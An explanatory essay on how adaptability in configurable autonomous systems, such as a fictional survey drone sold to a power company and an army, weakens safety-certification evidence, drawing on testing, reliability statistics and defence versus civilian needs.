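# Adaptability and safety certification in configurable autonomous systems, defence and civilian

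## What is a configurable autonomous system, and what does certifying one mean?

A configurable autonomous system is a machine that works with little or no direct human control and whose behaviour can be changed after delivery by its owner, its maker or its own software. Examples include survey drones, driverless lorries and robotic farm machines. Companies increasingly sell them with menus, options and updates. If such a machine could injure people, its maker or operator usually needs an authority's approval before it enters use. The authority bases its approval on evidence about one defined version, so any later change may mean the evidence no longer applies.

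Aerospace engineers share no single definition of autonomy, according to Aviation Week's *Agility Matters* (2024). In *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), a task force of specialists defines an autonomous system as one that achieves goals "within delegated and bounded authority", either independently or with limited outside control. In other words, a person or organisation lets the machine make certain choices, within limits. An operator might tell a drone to photograph forty pylons and let it choose the order and the path, provided it stays below 120 m and inside a boundary on a map. The limits are often adjustable, so a user who moves the boundary also changes how much authority the machine has.

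The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the EU's civil aviation regulator, uses "autonomous" more narrowly. In *Drones (UAS)*, its answers to common questions, EASA describes an automatic drone as one that flies a route the operator fixed beforehand and relies on a remote pilot when something unforeseen happens. An autonomous drone handles unforeseen emergencies without a pilot, with the help of artificial intelligence. The AIAA task force does not require AI and treats machine learning as one possible route to autonomy, with its own verification difficulties.

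*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a machine's level of autonomy, meaning how independently it works, from its scope, meaning how much it can do independently. It compares a vacuum cleaner that crosses a room and avoids obstacles with a better model that also schedules its own cleaning. Customers who pay for extra features are often buying wider scope, and the machine may need more human help with the new functions than with the old ones.

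Configuration means everything that can differ between two copies of the same product: settings, options, loaded data, software modules and the weights of any machine-learned model. The word has legal force in aviation. In the US rules, eCFR's *Part 21—Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* defines an aircraft's "type design" to include the drawings and specifications that define "the configuration and the design features" of the product shown to comply. UK CAA's *21.A.31 Type design* has almost the same wording. A certificate therefore covers a particular configuration, and two aircraft with the same model name may not both fall under it. Under the US rules, once an applicant has shown that an aircraft conforms to its type design, the applicant may not change the aircraft before the official tests without permission.

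Adaptability is the extent to which the user, the maker or the system itself can change the behaviour after approval.

### One drone, two buyers

In this fictitious example, a manufacturer builds a 25 kg survey drone with a camera, a laser scanner, software that plans the drone's flights and a machine-learned model that recognises objects in pictures. It sells the drone to a power company, which uses it to inspect transmission lines, and to an army, which uses it to scout the ground ahead of its troops. Each customer wants six changes.

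| Form of adaptability | The power company wants to | The army wants to |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a setting | Reduce the minimum distance from live wires from 15 m to 8 m | Lengthen the time the drone flies on after losing its radio link |
| Selecting an option | Fit a thermal camera in place of the laser scanner | Fit an encrypted radio |
| Loading mission or site data | Load a map of pylons and no-fly areas for a new region | Load terrain and threat maps before each flight |
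| Replacing a software module | Install a route planner that covers both sides of a line in one pass | Install its own route planner, which keeps the drone behind hills |
| Installing a retrained model | Recognise a new type of insulator | Recognise vehicles under camouflage nets |
| Learning in service | Let the flight controller adjust itself to gusts around pylons | Let the navigation software improve its matching of landmarks while an enemy jams satellite signals |

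The rows are ordered by how much each change disturbs the evidence, from least to most. A setting is a value the user picks from a range fixed by the maker. The maker can test that range before sale, including both ends, so a clearance of 8 m may already have test results. An option is a component or function that the maker offers as a choice. The maker can test each option too, but ten options that a buyer may take or leave give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible drones, and few makers will flight-test them all.

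Users supply mission and site data, often long after delivery. The maker can test how the software handles valid and corrupt maps, but cannot test it on a map that does not exist yet. Settings and loaded files are both parameter data, which are values that change how software behaves without changing its code.

Replacing a module changes the code, and the consequences depend on what the module does. Mission software determines what the vehicle does to achieve its task, while flight-critical software keeps the vehicle safely under control. AIAA compares the layers of an autonomous system to a general who chooses the goals, a lieutenant who turns them into movements and a private who carries out the orders. In the survey drone, the route planner corresponds to the lieutenant and the code that holds the aircraft level corresponds to the private. The task force says research has yet to establish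 how to design such layers so that engineers can swap and verify them while preserving safety.

A machine-learned model's outputs depend on its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Retraining can change how the model responds to pictures unrelated to the new insulator, even if no code changes. If the weights stay fixed between updates, engineers call the model frozen. With online learning, the weights keep changing during operation, so a drone lands with different weights from those it had at takeoff.

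In its roadmap for AI safety, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, wants separate assurance methods for "learned (static) AI", which is frozen, and "learning (dynamic) AI", which keeps learning. Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that a system that keeps learning may adapt for the worse and weaken its "original safety profile".

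This order is based on the evidence each change requires, which does not always match the danger it poses. Reducing the drone's clearance from live wires to 8 m changes only a setting, but a gust could then blow the drone into the line. Adding a module that sorts photographs after landing replaces code but endangers nobody.

### The vocabulary of approval

People in aerospace often use the terms for this work interchangeably, as AIAA observes, but each names a different activity. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification. If the specification requires the survey drone to stop at least 5 m short of its boundary, testers can fly it at the boundary a hundred times and measure where it stops. Validation checks whether the system does what its user needs. The drone could meet the 5 m requirement every time and still fail validation if the power company needs it to survey lines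 that run closer to the boundary than that.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will safely do what its makers intend. For the boundary function, the evidence might include those hundred flights, a review of the code and an analysis of what happens when the position sensor fails. A safety case arranges such evidence into an argument. It is one kind of assurance case, which Fisher and colleagues describe as a structured set of reasons for accepting a system in its planned role, judged on particular concerns such as safety or security. The drone's safety case might start from the claim that the drone will not injure people near a power line, divide that into claims about navigation, batteries and loss of control, and support each with test results or analysis.

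In aviation, developers set the rigour of development for each function by its development assurance level (DAL), which runs from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Software that labels photographs for the power company's archive could be level E, but the software that keeps a 25 kg drone in the air would need a more rigorous level. According to AIAA, the rigour an authority expects also depends on how and where the system is used, so the same terms may be applied differently to a small uncrewed aircraft than to a large passenger aircraft to reach an acceptable level of safety.

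The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed and shown to work. For the survey drone, it might be daylight, wind below 12 m/s, no ice and a working satellite signal. An army that flies the drone through jamming has left this domain. Evidence that a system works can stop applying when its surroundings change, even if its configuration does not.

Certification is a competent authority's finding that a defined system meets the applicable safety requirements. The assessment is legal rather than scientific, as Fisher and colleagues point out, though it draws on technical evidence. For an ordinary US type certificate, under the rules in eCFR, the applicant submits the type design, test reports and calculations. The FAA must then find that the product meets the requirements, or that other features compensate for any unmet requirement by providing an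 equivalent level of safety. It must also find that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe for its category. Before that, the system must be certifiable, meaning that someone can produce enough evidence for such a finding. The army's self-improving navigation software might work very well and still not be certifiable if nobody can show how it will behave after another month of learning.

Airworthiness is an aircraft's fitness for safe flight, but the standard definitions differ in a way that matters for configurable products. SKYbrary's *Airworthiness* gives two. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for civil aviation, considers an aircraft airworthy if it matches its approved design and is in a condition to fly safely. The British Ministry of Defence defines airworthiness as the ability to operate without significant hazard to crew, passengers or third parties.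 A survey drone with an excellent but unapproved route planner would fail the civil definition because it no longer matches its approved design. Under the military definition, an assessor would need to establish how the planner affects hazard.

### Who decides

In civil aviation, a regulator independent of the user makes the decision, and how much it examines depends on the risk. Under the EU's rules, as EASA explains them, a drone needs a certificate of airworthiness only when the risk of the operation requires it. The least strict category, "open", covers only non-autonomous drones under 25 kg. The survey drone is autonomous and too heavy, so it doesn't qualify. It belongs in the "specific" category, where national aviation authorities approve the operation and, for higher-risk work, EASA certifies the aircraft.

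Risk in this category is graded in six specific assurance and integrity levels, SAIL I to VI. EASA (2021) announced that it would issue a full type certificate for designs at SAIL V and VI and a lighter "design verification report" at SAIL III and IV. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III*, the agency has since prepared a system of manufacturers' declarations for SAIL III, while SAIL IV still requires the report. If the power company's lines pass over villages and its flights fall under SAIL IV, EASA examines the design and writes a report. That report is a lesser document than a type certificate, but it is still an authority's finding about a defined design, so "certificate" can refer to both in discussing how later changes affect them.

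American law is less settled for such a drone. Under the type-certification rules in eCFR, the FAA can approve restricted-category aircraft for special purposes that include aerial surveying and patrolling power lines. The separate rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight was still under government review on 3 December 2026, four days before its deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

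The army's drone falls under a military authority, which belongs to the same state as the user. European military authorities use a common list of criteria, MAWA Forum's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018), to set an aircraft's certification basis, meaning the requirements it must meet. They can tailor the list, for instance for a drone that its designers consider expendable. Tailoring is not meant to relax the criteria, and for military operations it may make them harder to meet. In the US Air Force, an official with delegated technical authority determines whether a modification affects airworthiness, according to a bulletin from the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness. A military authority works for a state that would suffer from a crash but also from going without the drone, so it has reasons to weigh risk differently from a civil regulator, which does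 not need the drone it is judging.

Evidence gathered for one system can support approval in the other. The Camcopter S-100, an uncrewed helicopter, obtained a design verification report from EASA after a programme that included 300 flight hours under the agency's observation. The report enabled the French Navy to issue its own military authorisation, according to ASDNews' *Camcopter S-100 Obtains 1st Ever EASA Design Verification Report* (2024). The survey drone's maker might be able to reuse its civil evidence in the same way, with extra evidence wherever military use goes beyond what the civil approval covers. However, MAWA Forum warns that an alteration without civil approval may invalidate all of an aircraft's civil certificates, so the army's drones could lose their civil status because of their encrypted radio, while the power company's drones keep theirs.

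The two buyers want twelve changes between them. Some are as small as changing a number in a menu, and others are continuous. After which of these changes does the certificate remain valid?

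## Why does changing a system weaken the evidence that it is safe?

After someone changes the survey drone, its earlier flights are evidence about a slightly different machine. Anyone who wants to rely on those flights must argue that the difference does not matter. The alternative is to test the changed drone from the beginning. Few makers can do that, because a configurable product has too many versions to test, and showing that even one version seldom fails takes a very long time.

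### Counting configurations

*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a control panel with 34 on/off switches, which has 2³⁴ possible settings, or about 17 billion. Testing them all at one per second would take more than 500 years.

Most of those tests are unnecessary if each fault depends on only a few switches. Suppose the software fails whenever switch 3 is on, switch 17 is off and switch 20 is on. One in eight settings contains that pattern, and testing any one of them would reveal the fault. Testers don't know in advance which three switches matter, so they can use a covering array, a set of tests in which every group of three switches goes through all eight of its on/off patterns at least once. This method is called t-way combinatorial testing, where t is the number of switches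 in each group.

There are 5,984 ways to choose three switches from 34, and each choice has eight possible on/off patterns, so the tests must cover 47,872 patterns. But each test sets all 34 switches, so it covers 5,984 patterns. Kuhn and colleagues need only 33 tests to cover every pattern of three switches, and 85 to cover every pattern of four.

The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where n is the number of settings, v is the number of values each can take and t is the number of settings in each group tested together. Because n enters only through the logarithm, extra settings add far fewer tests than extra values or larger groups do. In another of the guide's examples, a smartphone app must work across nine settings with three to five values each, or 172,800 configurations. Covering all pairs of settings takes 29 tests, all groups of three 137, all groups of four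 625 and all groups of six 9,168.

The survey drone's ten optional parts allow 1,024 configurations, but a set of 13 can cover every way of fitting or omitting any three parts. Each of the 13 would need a full test programme, which would be expensive but conceivable.

Whether groups of three are enough depends on how many conditions must coincide to make real software fail. NIST researchers and others studied this using failure reports from several kinds of software. The table gives the percentage of failures that a given number of conditions or fewer could trigger.

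| Software | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA scientific database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six conditions, and most needed one or two. One possible reason is that programs rarely make decisions that depend on many things at once. In the avionics code that Kuhn and colleagues discuss, 98% of the branching statements they counted involved three variables or fewer. But when researchers planted errors in an aircraft collision-avoidance program, testing conditions in groups of three would have exposed only 74% of the failures, and it took groups of five to expose them all.

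Kuhn and colleagues call these data "not conclusive". They also suggest that testing and use remove the simple faults first, so the faults left in a mature product may appear only when more conditions coincide. Testing also has practical limits. The drone's clearance from live wires can take any value between 8 m and 15 m, so testers have to pick a few. They might try 8, 8.1 and 15 m and miss a fault at 11.3 m. Someone must also know what the drone should do in each test, or nobody will notice when it does something else.

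Above all, a covering array cannot give a failure rate. By design, it includes unusual combinations that customers may never choose and weights them the same as popular ones. A maker whose 13 drones pass every test has found no fault, but cannot say whether the product will fail once in 1,000 hours or once in a million.

### Counting hours

To estimate a failure rate, an assessor needs operating experience, or tests that resemble it. Suppose that dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant rate of p per hour. The probability of operating for t hours without one is then e^(−pt). If t is so long that this probability has fallen to 5%, and no failure has occurred, the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p. Writing α for the 5%, the required time is

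t = ln(1/α) / p

The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so at 95% confidence the time is about three divided by the target rate.

| Target failure rate | One configuration | 20 configurations, each counted as a new system |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 6 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 60 billion hours |

A fleet of 100 survey drones, each flying 1,000 hours a year, could reach 300,000 hours in three years. If customers divided the drones evenly among 20 configurations, and each configuration needed its own 300,000 hours, the fleet would take 60 years. Meeting the stricter target would take 30,000 years even if all the drones were identical. These figures assume no failures, and a single failure raises the 300,000 hours to about 474,000.

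The stricter target comes from civil transport aircraft, where the most frequently quoted requirement is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, according to *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

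Littlewood and Strigini's paper is one of two from the early 1990s that made this argument well known. In the other, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli use the same constant-rate model but calculate how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure. For a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years.

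Simulation faster than real time can help, but mainly with software that acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could be tested to their target in 1.3 years. Flight-control software receives about ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. The survey drone's maker might be able to simulate enough emergency-landing decisions, but not enough hours of keeping the aircraft level. The simulated cases would also have to occur in the same proportions as the real ones.

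Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from a different argument. They calculate that if an observer knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer must either see the program run that long without failing or begin with very strong reasons for confidence in it.

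The same calculation applies to road vehicles. *Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a safety architecture for driverless cars, cites 275 million miles as the distance needed for 95% confidence that such cars kill fewer people than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had driven 20 million miles at that time. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had since analysed more than 270 million miles. But Waymo kept updating its software during those miles, so the latest version did not drive most of them.

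The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which a change may alter. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that a driverless car's failure rate can shift when its learned software changes or when the car moves to different roads. The hours from before such a change can't simply be added to the hours after it.

A program's record from before a change is weaker evidence afterwards, even though engineers usually change software to improve it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount. To be confident that a repaired program is at least as good as before, they argue, an assessor would need to know that the repair introduced no new fault, and the only way they see to learn this is to run the program for a long time.

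Successful repairs also bring smaller and smaller gains, because the most troublesome faults tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a command and control system, total testing time grew nearly 12-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

### Keeping some of the old evidence

Certification does not normally follow the worst case, in which all 20 configurations count as new systems, and aviation authorities do not demand three billion failure-free hours from software. The airliner software guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical failure rate, because its drafters found no method of estimating one that they could trust. It relies instead on good practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini consider this too weak to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹, but after a change, engineers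 may be able to repeat only some of the reviews, analyses and tests, because these concern particular requirements and pieces of code.

Engineers use change impact analysis to decide which safety checks to repeat. An analyst lists what has changed, then traces everything the change could affect: the modules that use its output, the data they share, the processor time they compete for and the requirements they help to meet. Evidence about anything changed or affected needs checking or replacing, and the rest remains valid.

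The power company's new route planner surveys both sides of a line in one pass. The analyst would certainly look at the module that follows the planned route. Less obviously, the tighter turns use more battery power, which could leave too little for an emergency landing. If the planner also takes longer to run, it might delay the code that keeps the drone level. The method assumes that the analyst has found all such effects. Littlewood and Strigini compare the problem to reinforcing one part of a mechanical structure, which can shift the strain to another part not designed to bear it. They advise keeping the interactions between parts few and simple, for instance by running separate functions on separate hardware.

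Regression testing can catch some of what the analyst misses. Engineers rerun the old tests on the new version and investigate any result that differs. This works only if the old tests exercise whatever the change has broken and their expected results are still correct. A test that requires the drone to stay 15 m from live wires is no longer valid once the customer has chosen 8 m. If 10,000 simulated flights faithfully represent real ones, are independent of one another and all succeed, the same arithmetic as before gives 95% confidence only that fewer than three flights in 10,000 will fail. The evidence is weaker if all the simulations use similar conditions, such as a calm morning.

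A mathematical proof can cover a range of settings. Suppose the survey drone flies at speed v, reacts within τ seconds and brakes at a rate of at least a m/s². It then stops within vτ + v²/(2a) metres. At 12 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and braking of 3 m/s², that is 6 + 24 = 30 m. If the software always starts braking 35 m from the boundary, the drone will stop at least 5 m short of it at any speed up to 12 m/s, wherever the user draws the line. Test flights could never cover all these cases. Engineers can also use the proof to see what to check after a change. If the customer fits a heavier camera, they need to confirm that the drone still brakes at 3 m/s², and if it does, the rest of the proof holds.

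The 3 m/s² figure might be wrong in a strong tailwind, or the code might not do what the formula assumes. Littlewood and Strigini caution that proofs may contain mistakes, and that they apply to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real thing. Proof-checking software has done much to reduce the danger of mistakes since 1993, but it cannot check whether the description is accurate.

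### Replacing software with a version thought to be better

Statisticians have also tried to calculate how much an old version's record counts as evidence that a new version is reliable. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider replacing software, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system, with a version expected to be at least as good. They measure reliability by the probability that the software fails when it has to act.

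In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and revises it as test results arrive. Few assessors could justify a complete prior for new software, so conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that they can defend. It then uses the prior that gives the worst result among all those that fit these beliefs.

For example, an assessor might be 99% sure that the old version fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old. Before any tests of the new version, the worst-case estimate is that it fails on 11% of demands, because the assessor's doubts allow for a version that always fails. Ten successful tests reduce the estimate to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%. Further tests hardly reduce it, because the assessor's beliefs are still consistent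 with an old version that fails exactly once in 1,000 demands and a new version that fails just as often.

To reach a lower worst-case estimate, the assessor needs reason to think that the old version was much better than that, or even had no faults. If the assessor is 50% confident that it had none, 10,000 successful tests bring the estimate down to about four failures in 100,000 demands.

Evidence from an old version of a system can save less testing than hoped. In one example, the assessor knows the old version in detail and is certain that the new one is no worse. After 100,000 successful tests, the conservative estimate is 2.6 failures in 100,000 demands. An assessor who ignored the old version would need about 175,000 tests to claim that figure with 99% confidence. But if the first assessor is only 90% sure that the new version is no worse, the estimate after 100,000 tests is 11 failures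 in 100,000 demands. An assessor who ignored the old version could claim that figure, again with 99% confidence, after about 40,000 tests. The comparison is rough because the first method estimates an average and the second sets a limit. Still, it suggests that old evidence saves much testing only when the assessor is almost certain that the change did no harm.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that it is optimistic to skip this method and use what is known about the old version as the prior for the new one, even if the new version is definitely no worse. The old version might have been terrible, and the copied prior allows for that, but a few successful tests soon rule out a terrible new version. They do not rule out one that has improved from terrible to merely poor, since poor software can pass many tests before it fails. In the example with 100,000 tests and complete certainty, the copied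 prior gives an estimate of about 0.9 failures in 100,000, a third of the conservative figure.

The method's weak point is the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified this confidence. They suggest 50% for a simple bug fix, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. The method also assumes that the job and the surroundings stay the same, so it does not cover many of the changes that customers want. Flying 8 m from live wires is harder than flying 15 m away, so the power company cannot claim that its new setting is no worse.

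Littlewood and colleagues expect their mathematics to apply when an unchanged system moves to new surroundings that are no more demanding than the old. They warn that this can be misjudged, as when engineers reused a guidance component from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, mistakenly believing that the new rocket would be no harder on it. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) develops the idea for driverless cars that move into a new area. Its method combines evidence from before and after the move, giving a weight to the new evidence, and can reduce the new driving required. The assessor must still have good reason to believe that a failure is no more likely in the new area. That belief would be hard to defend for a survey drone that moves from farmland to mountains.

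A maker can also limit how many people are exposed while evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company releases vehicles in stages and uses the safe operation of each stage to support predictions about the next. The survey drone's maker could install a new route planner on five drones before the other 95. This lowers the risk from a bad change, but showing a given failure rate still takes the same total number of hours.

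### Why neural networks make it harder

In conventional software, an engineer can usually point to the code that implements a requirement. If the drone must stop 5 m short of its boundary, certain lines measure the distance and others start the braking. Change impact analysis depends on these links between requirements and code. A neural network that recognises insulators has no particular lines or weights for recognising cracked ones. It uses a large share of its weights to produce each answer, and each weight contributes to many answers.

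Retraining the model to recognise a new insulator can therefore alter how it responds to an old one in fog. The list of altered weights does not reveal which responses will change, so an analyst who traces the effects inside the model has to mark all of its behaviour as possibly affected, even after a small update. Retraining only the final layer does not solve this, because every picture passes through it.

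A model's average score can rise even when a change introduces new errors. Suppose the old model labels 9,900 of 10,000 test pictures correctly and the new one labels 9,920 correctly. The new model might have corrected 90 old errors and made 70 new ones. If the new errors are all on pictures of cracked insulators, the power company is worse off. Engineers can find such errors through regression testing if they compare the models picture by picture, but only for the kinds of picture in the test set.

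Other ways of reusing old evidence are also hard to apply to machine-learned components. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, report that proofs are very hard to apply directly to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that developers are now building into vehicles and drones. The networks are too big, and it is hard to state precisely what they should do. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) doubts that data from earlier versions can support a reliability claim for a machine-learned component, because nobody can adequately explain how the model works. Without such an explanation, an assessor using the conservative Bayesian method would struggle to justify 90% confidence that the retrained model is no worse than the earlier one.

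Impact analysis can still work outside the network. Zheng and colleagues recommend explicit boundaries around learned components, with rules for what may cross them and independent checks on the components' output. If the insulator model only labels photographs after landing, an analyst can treat the whole model as changed and still show that retraining cannot affect the flight. The army's landmark-matching software has no such separation, because the drone steers by its output.

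## How do defence and civilian users differ in what they need?

Gathering new evidence takes time, and the survey drone's two buyers differ in how long they can wait. If an update takes three months, the power company keeps inspecting lines with its old route planner, but soldiers waiting for a model that recognises vehicles under new camouflage nets may drive into an ambush. The buyers also differ in what they want from the drone when something goes wrong and in who has to trust it.

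### What users change, and how often

*Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* (West, Keene and colleagues), an Australian Army Journal article by two Australian Army officers and their co-authors, calls for soldiers to be able to modify robots and drones between engagements. A unit might fit a different sensor or radio, retrain the model that recognises enemy vehicles, or set a route-clearing robot to prioritise speed over stealth. Software updates should ideally arrive within 24 to 48 hours of the observation that prompted them, and preparing, checking and installing an update should take 72 hours at most. West and colleagues consider changes in the middle of a fight unrealistic with current technology.

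A menu of approved settings would not be enough for defence users. For example, if a jammer that blocks the radio links of hostile drones can use only frequencies certified in advance, the enemy can switch to another one and fly past the jammer. West and colleagues call choosing from a fixed menu "flexibility" and reserve "adaptability" for changes that respond to something new in the surroundings or in the enemy's behaviour.

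In one of their cases, from Ukraine in mid-2022, Russian troops began to use camouflage and decoys that confused the object-recognition software on small Ukrainian drones. Ukrainian soldiers worked with volunteer programmers, who retrained the model on new pictures. Within days, drones in the field had a software patch and could find Russian positions again. The account doesn't give the exact number of days or the detection rates before and after the patch, and one case from 2022 can't establish how often units managed this or how fast they do it now. It does suggest that an army under pressure will update its drones in days, with or without an approval process. West and colleagues warn that improvised changes may skip quality checks, and that units that each find their own programmers may end up with drones that no longer work together.

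Three days also leave little time to gather evidence from flying. An army that kept 100 drones in the air for 72 hours would collect 7,200 flying hours. If no dangerous failure occurred, it could claim with 95% confidence only that such failures happen less than once in about 2,400 hours. To claim less than one in 100,000 hours, it would need about 300,000 hours without such a failure. A three-day update therefore has to rely on other evidence, such as proof that the new software cannot affect the flight, or on a commander's willingness to accept more risk.

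Armies want faster changes than most civilian users do, but they often buy through slower channels. AIAA's task force finds that government buyers struggle with fast-moving technology because they fix the requirements at the start of long programmes. The Australian forces also have no standing process for changing the software of autonomous systems in the field, according to West and colleagues, and a unit that finds a fault in a model typically cannot fix it without triggering several stages of certification. Electronic warfare offers a precedent for such changes, as a joint support unit already sends aircraft new data files when enemy radars change.

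Military users are concerned with reliability as well as speed. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an American policy paper on autonomous weapons, argues for certification before the government awards a contract, so that the armed forces and Congress know where a system can be trusted and where it will probably fail. With updates every three days, that knowledge would soon be out of date unless the certificate also limited what an update could change.

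Civilian systems more often change to suit a customer, a site or a fleet. Waymo has made all three kinds of change. In November 2025 it began offering freeway rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, first to riders who had opted in to new features, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported. It also wanted to serve more of California and add a new type of vehicle, the Ojai. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger area in northern California on 21 November 2025, according to a Waymo map. Waymo still needed permission to carry passengers under the new arrangements, and applied for it on 28 January 2026. The California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved the application on 14 August, more than six months later.

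Waymo could keep carrying passengers in its existing areas while it waited. A civilian company can usually choose when to make a change, whereas an army may have to respond to one the enemy has made. Civilian products can also change quickly, and Waymo regularly updates its driving software.

Certification can also cost armed forces more per aircraft. AIAA notes that a civil manufacturer can spread the cost over a large fleet, while armed forces have many different needs and operate their aircraft on a smaller scale. If approving a change cost $2 million, a company installing it on 1,000 drones would pay $2,000 per drone, while an army installing it on 20 would pay $100,000 per drone. The enemy might also make the army's change useless within a month.

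### When stopping is not safe

Resilience is the ability to keep performing, or to recover, under damage, interference or unforeseen conditions. *Towards a Resilience Assurance Model for Robotic Autonomous Systems* (Campean, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes resilience by design, which engineers build in beforehand, from resilience by reaction, which is how the system responds after a failure. A spare position sensor in the survey drone would be resilience by design, while switching to navigation by landmarks after losing the satellite signal would be resilience by reaction, though engineers have to design that ability too.

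A civilian vehicle in difficulty can usually stop. A driverless lorry can pull onto the hard shoulder, and a power company's drone can land in an empty field. But stopping interrupts the service that users rely on. Campean and colleagues imagine a family whose autonomous car takes the children to school. The parents need the car to arrive safely and on time throughout the school year, without strange noises or manoeuvres that frighten the children. A car that pulled over whenever it was uncertain might never hurt anyone, but it might also make the children late too often to be useful.

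In combat, a drone that lands may never be recovered, and the enemy may obtain its encrypted radio and its pictures. If a drone loses contact, circling until contact returns can be just as bad because, as AIAA explains, it may run out of fuel and crash. The task force accepts circling as a possible plan where nobody is on board and no enemy is near, but not in contested areas. The army therefore wants its drone to fly on for longer after losing its radio link.

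The two buyers would also buy different backups. AIAA points out that data may be the most valuable product of a reconnaissance flight, so losing the pictures can be worse than losing the aircraft. The army might therefore buy a second way to transmit pictures before it bought a parachute. The power company, which flies over villages and can repeat a failed survey the next day, would probably buy the parachute first.

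An enemy also looks for the conditions in which a machine fails. Suppose the landmark-matching software fails only when low sun glints off wet roofs, which happens on one flight in 10,000. A civilian user might accept that rate, but an enemy who discovers the weakness can lay reflective sheets on the roofs and cause the failure on every flight. The calculations that turn failure-free hours into a failure rate assume that failures occur at random, so they are of little use when someone causes failures on purpose.

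US Marines similarly got past an AI surveillance system in a training exercise that West and colleagues describe. They turned somersaults, hid under cardboard boxes and walked in single file, and the system missed them because its training images had not included people moving like that. Restarting such a system would get it working again but leave the same weakness. West and colleagues therefore want resilience combined with adaptation, so that a trick that works on the first day fails after engineers retrain the model.

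Armed forces sometimes deliberately bypass safety protections in action so that equipment keeps running, even if this may ruin it. This is called battleshort, after the practice of short-circuiting fuses before a battle. Some of these protections, such as fuses, shut equipment down before it damages itself. Others, called safety interlocks, prevent an action while a dangerous condition exists. AIAA gives the example of a lift that cannot move while its door is open. A warship under missile attack might use battleshort because keeping its radar working during the attack matters more than preventing damage to it.

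Suppose the survey drone's software forces a landing whenever a motor overheats. Over enemy ground, landing would almost certainly mean losing the drone. If flying on for ten minutes has a 10% chance of burning out the motor, the army is better off bypassing the limit. Over a village at home, bypassing it would be reckless, because a burnt-out motor could drop a 25 kg drone on someone, while landing in a field would only lose an hour's work.

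Bypassing protections with a battleshort switch effectively creates another configuration, which tests with the protections on do not cover. The maker can test it separately, for instance by running motors past their limit on a bench until they fail, so that a commander knows roughly how many minutes the bypass is likely to gain. Designers can restrict the bypass to protections that save equipment and keep those that save people, such as a lock that stops the propellers while a technician works on them. They can also fit a warning light and a cover over the switch to reduce the chance that someone flies home over a village with the protections off.

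### Who bears the risk

AIAA's task force divides the people an aircraft might harm into three groups. First parties, such as passengers, are connected to the operation. Second parties are other airspace users. Third parties are bystanders on the ground.

Civil rules protect first, second and third parties, partly by the same means. If a passenger aircraft does not crash, its passengers and the people beneath it are safe. According to AIAA, design and operating requirements that protect first parties therefore protect third parties "by proxy". They also help to keep aircraft apart, which protects second parties. A drone has nobody on board, so third parties get no protection by proxy, and a civil regulator that wants to protect the villagers under a power line has to consider them directly.

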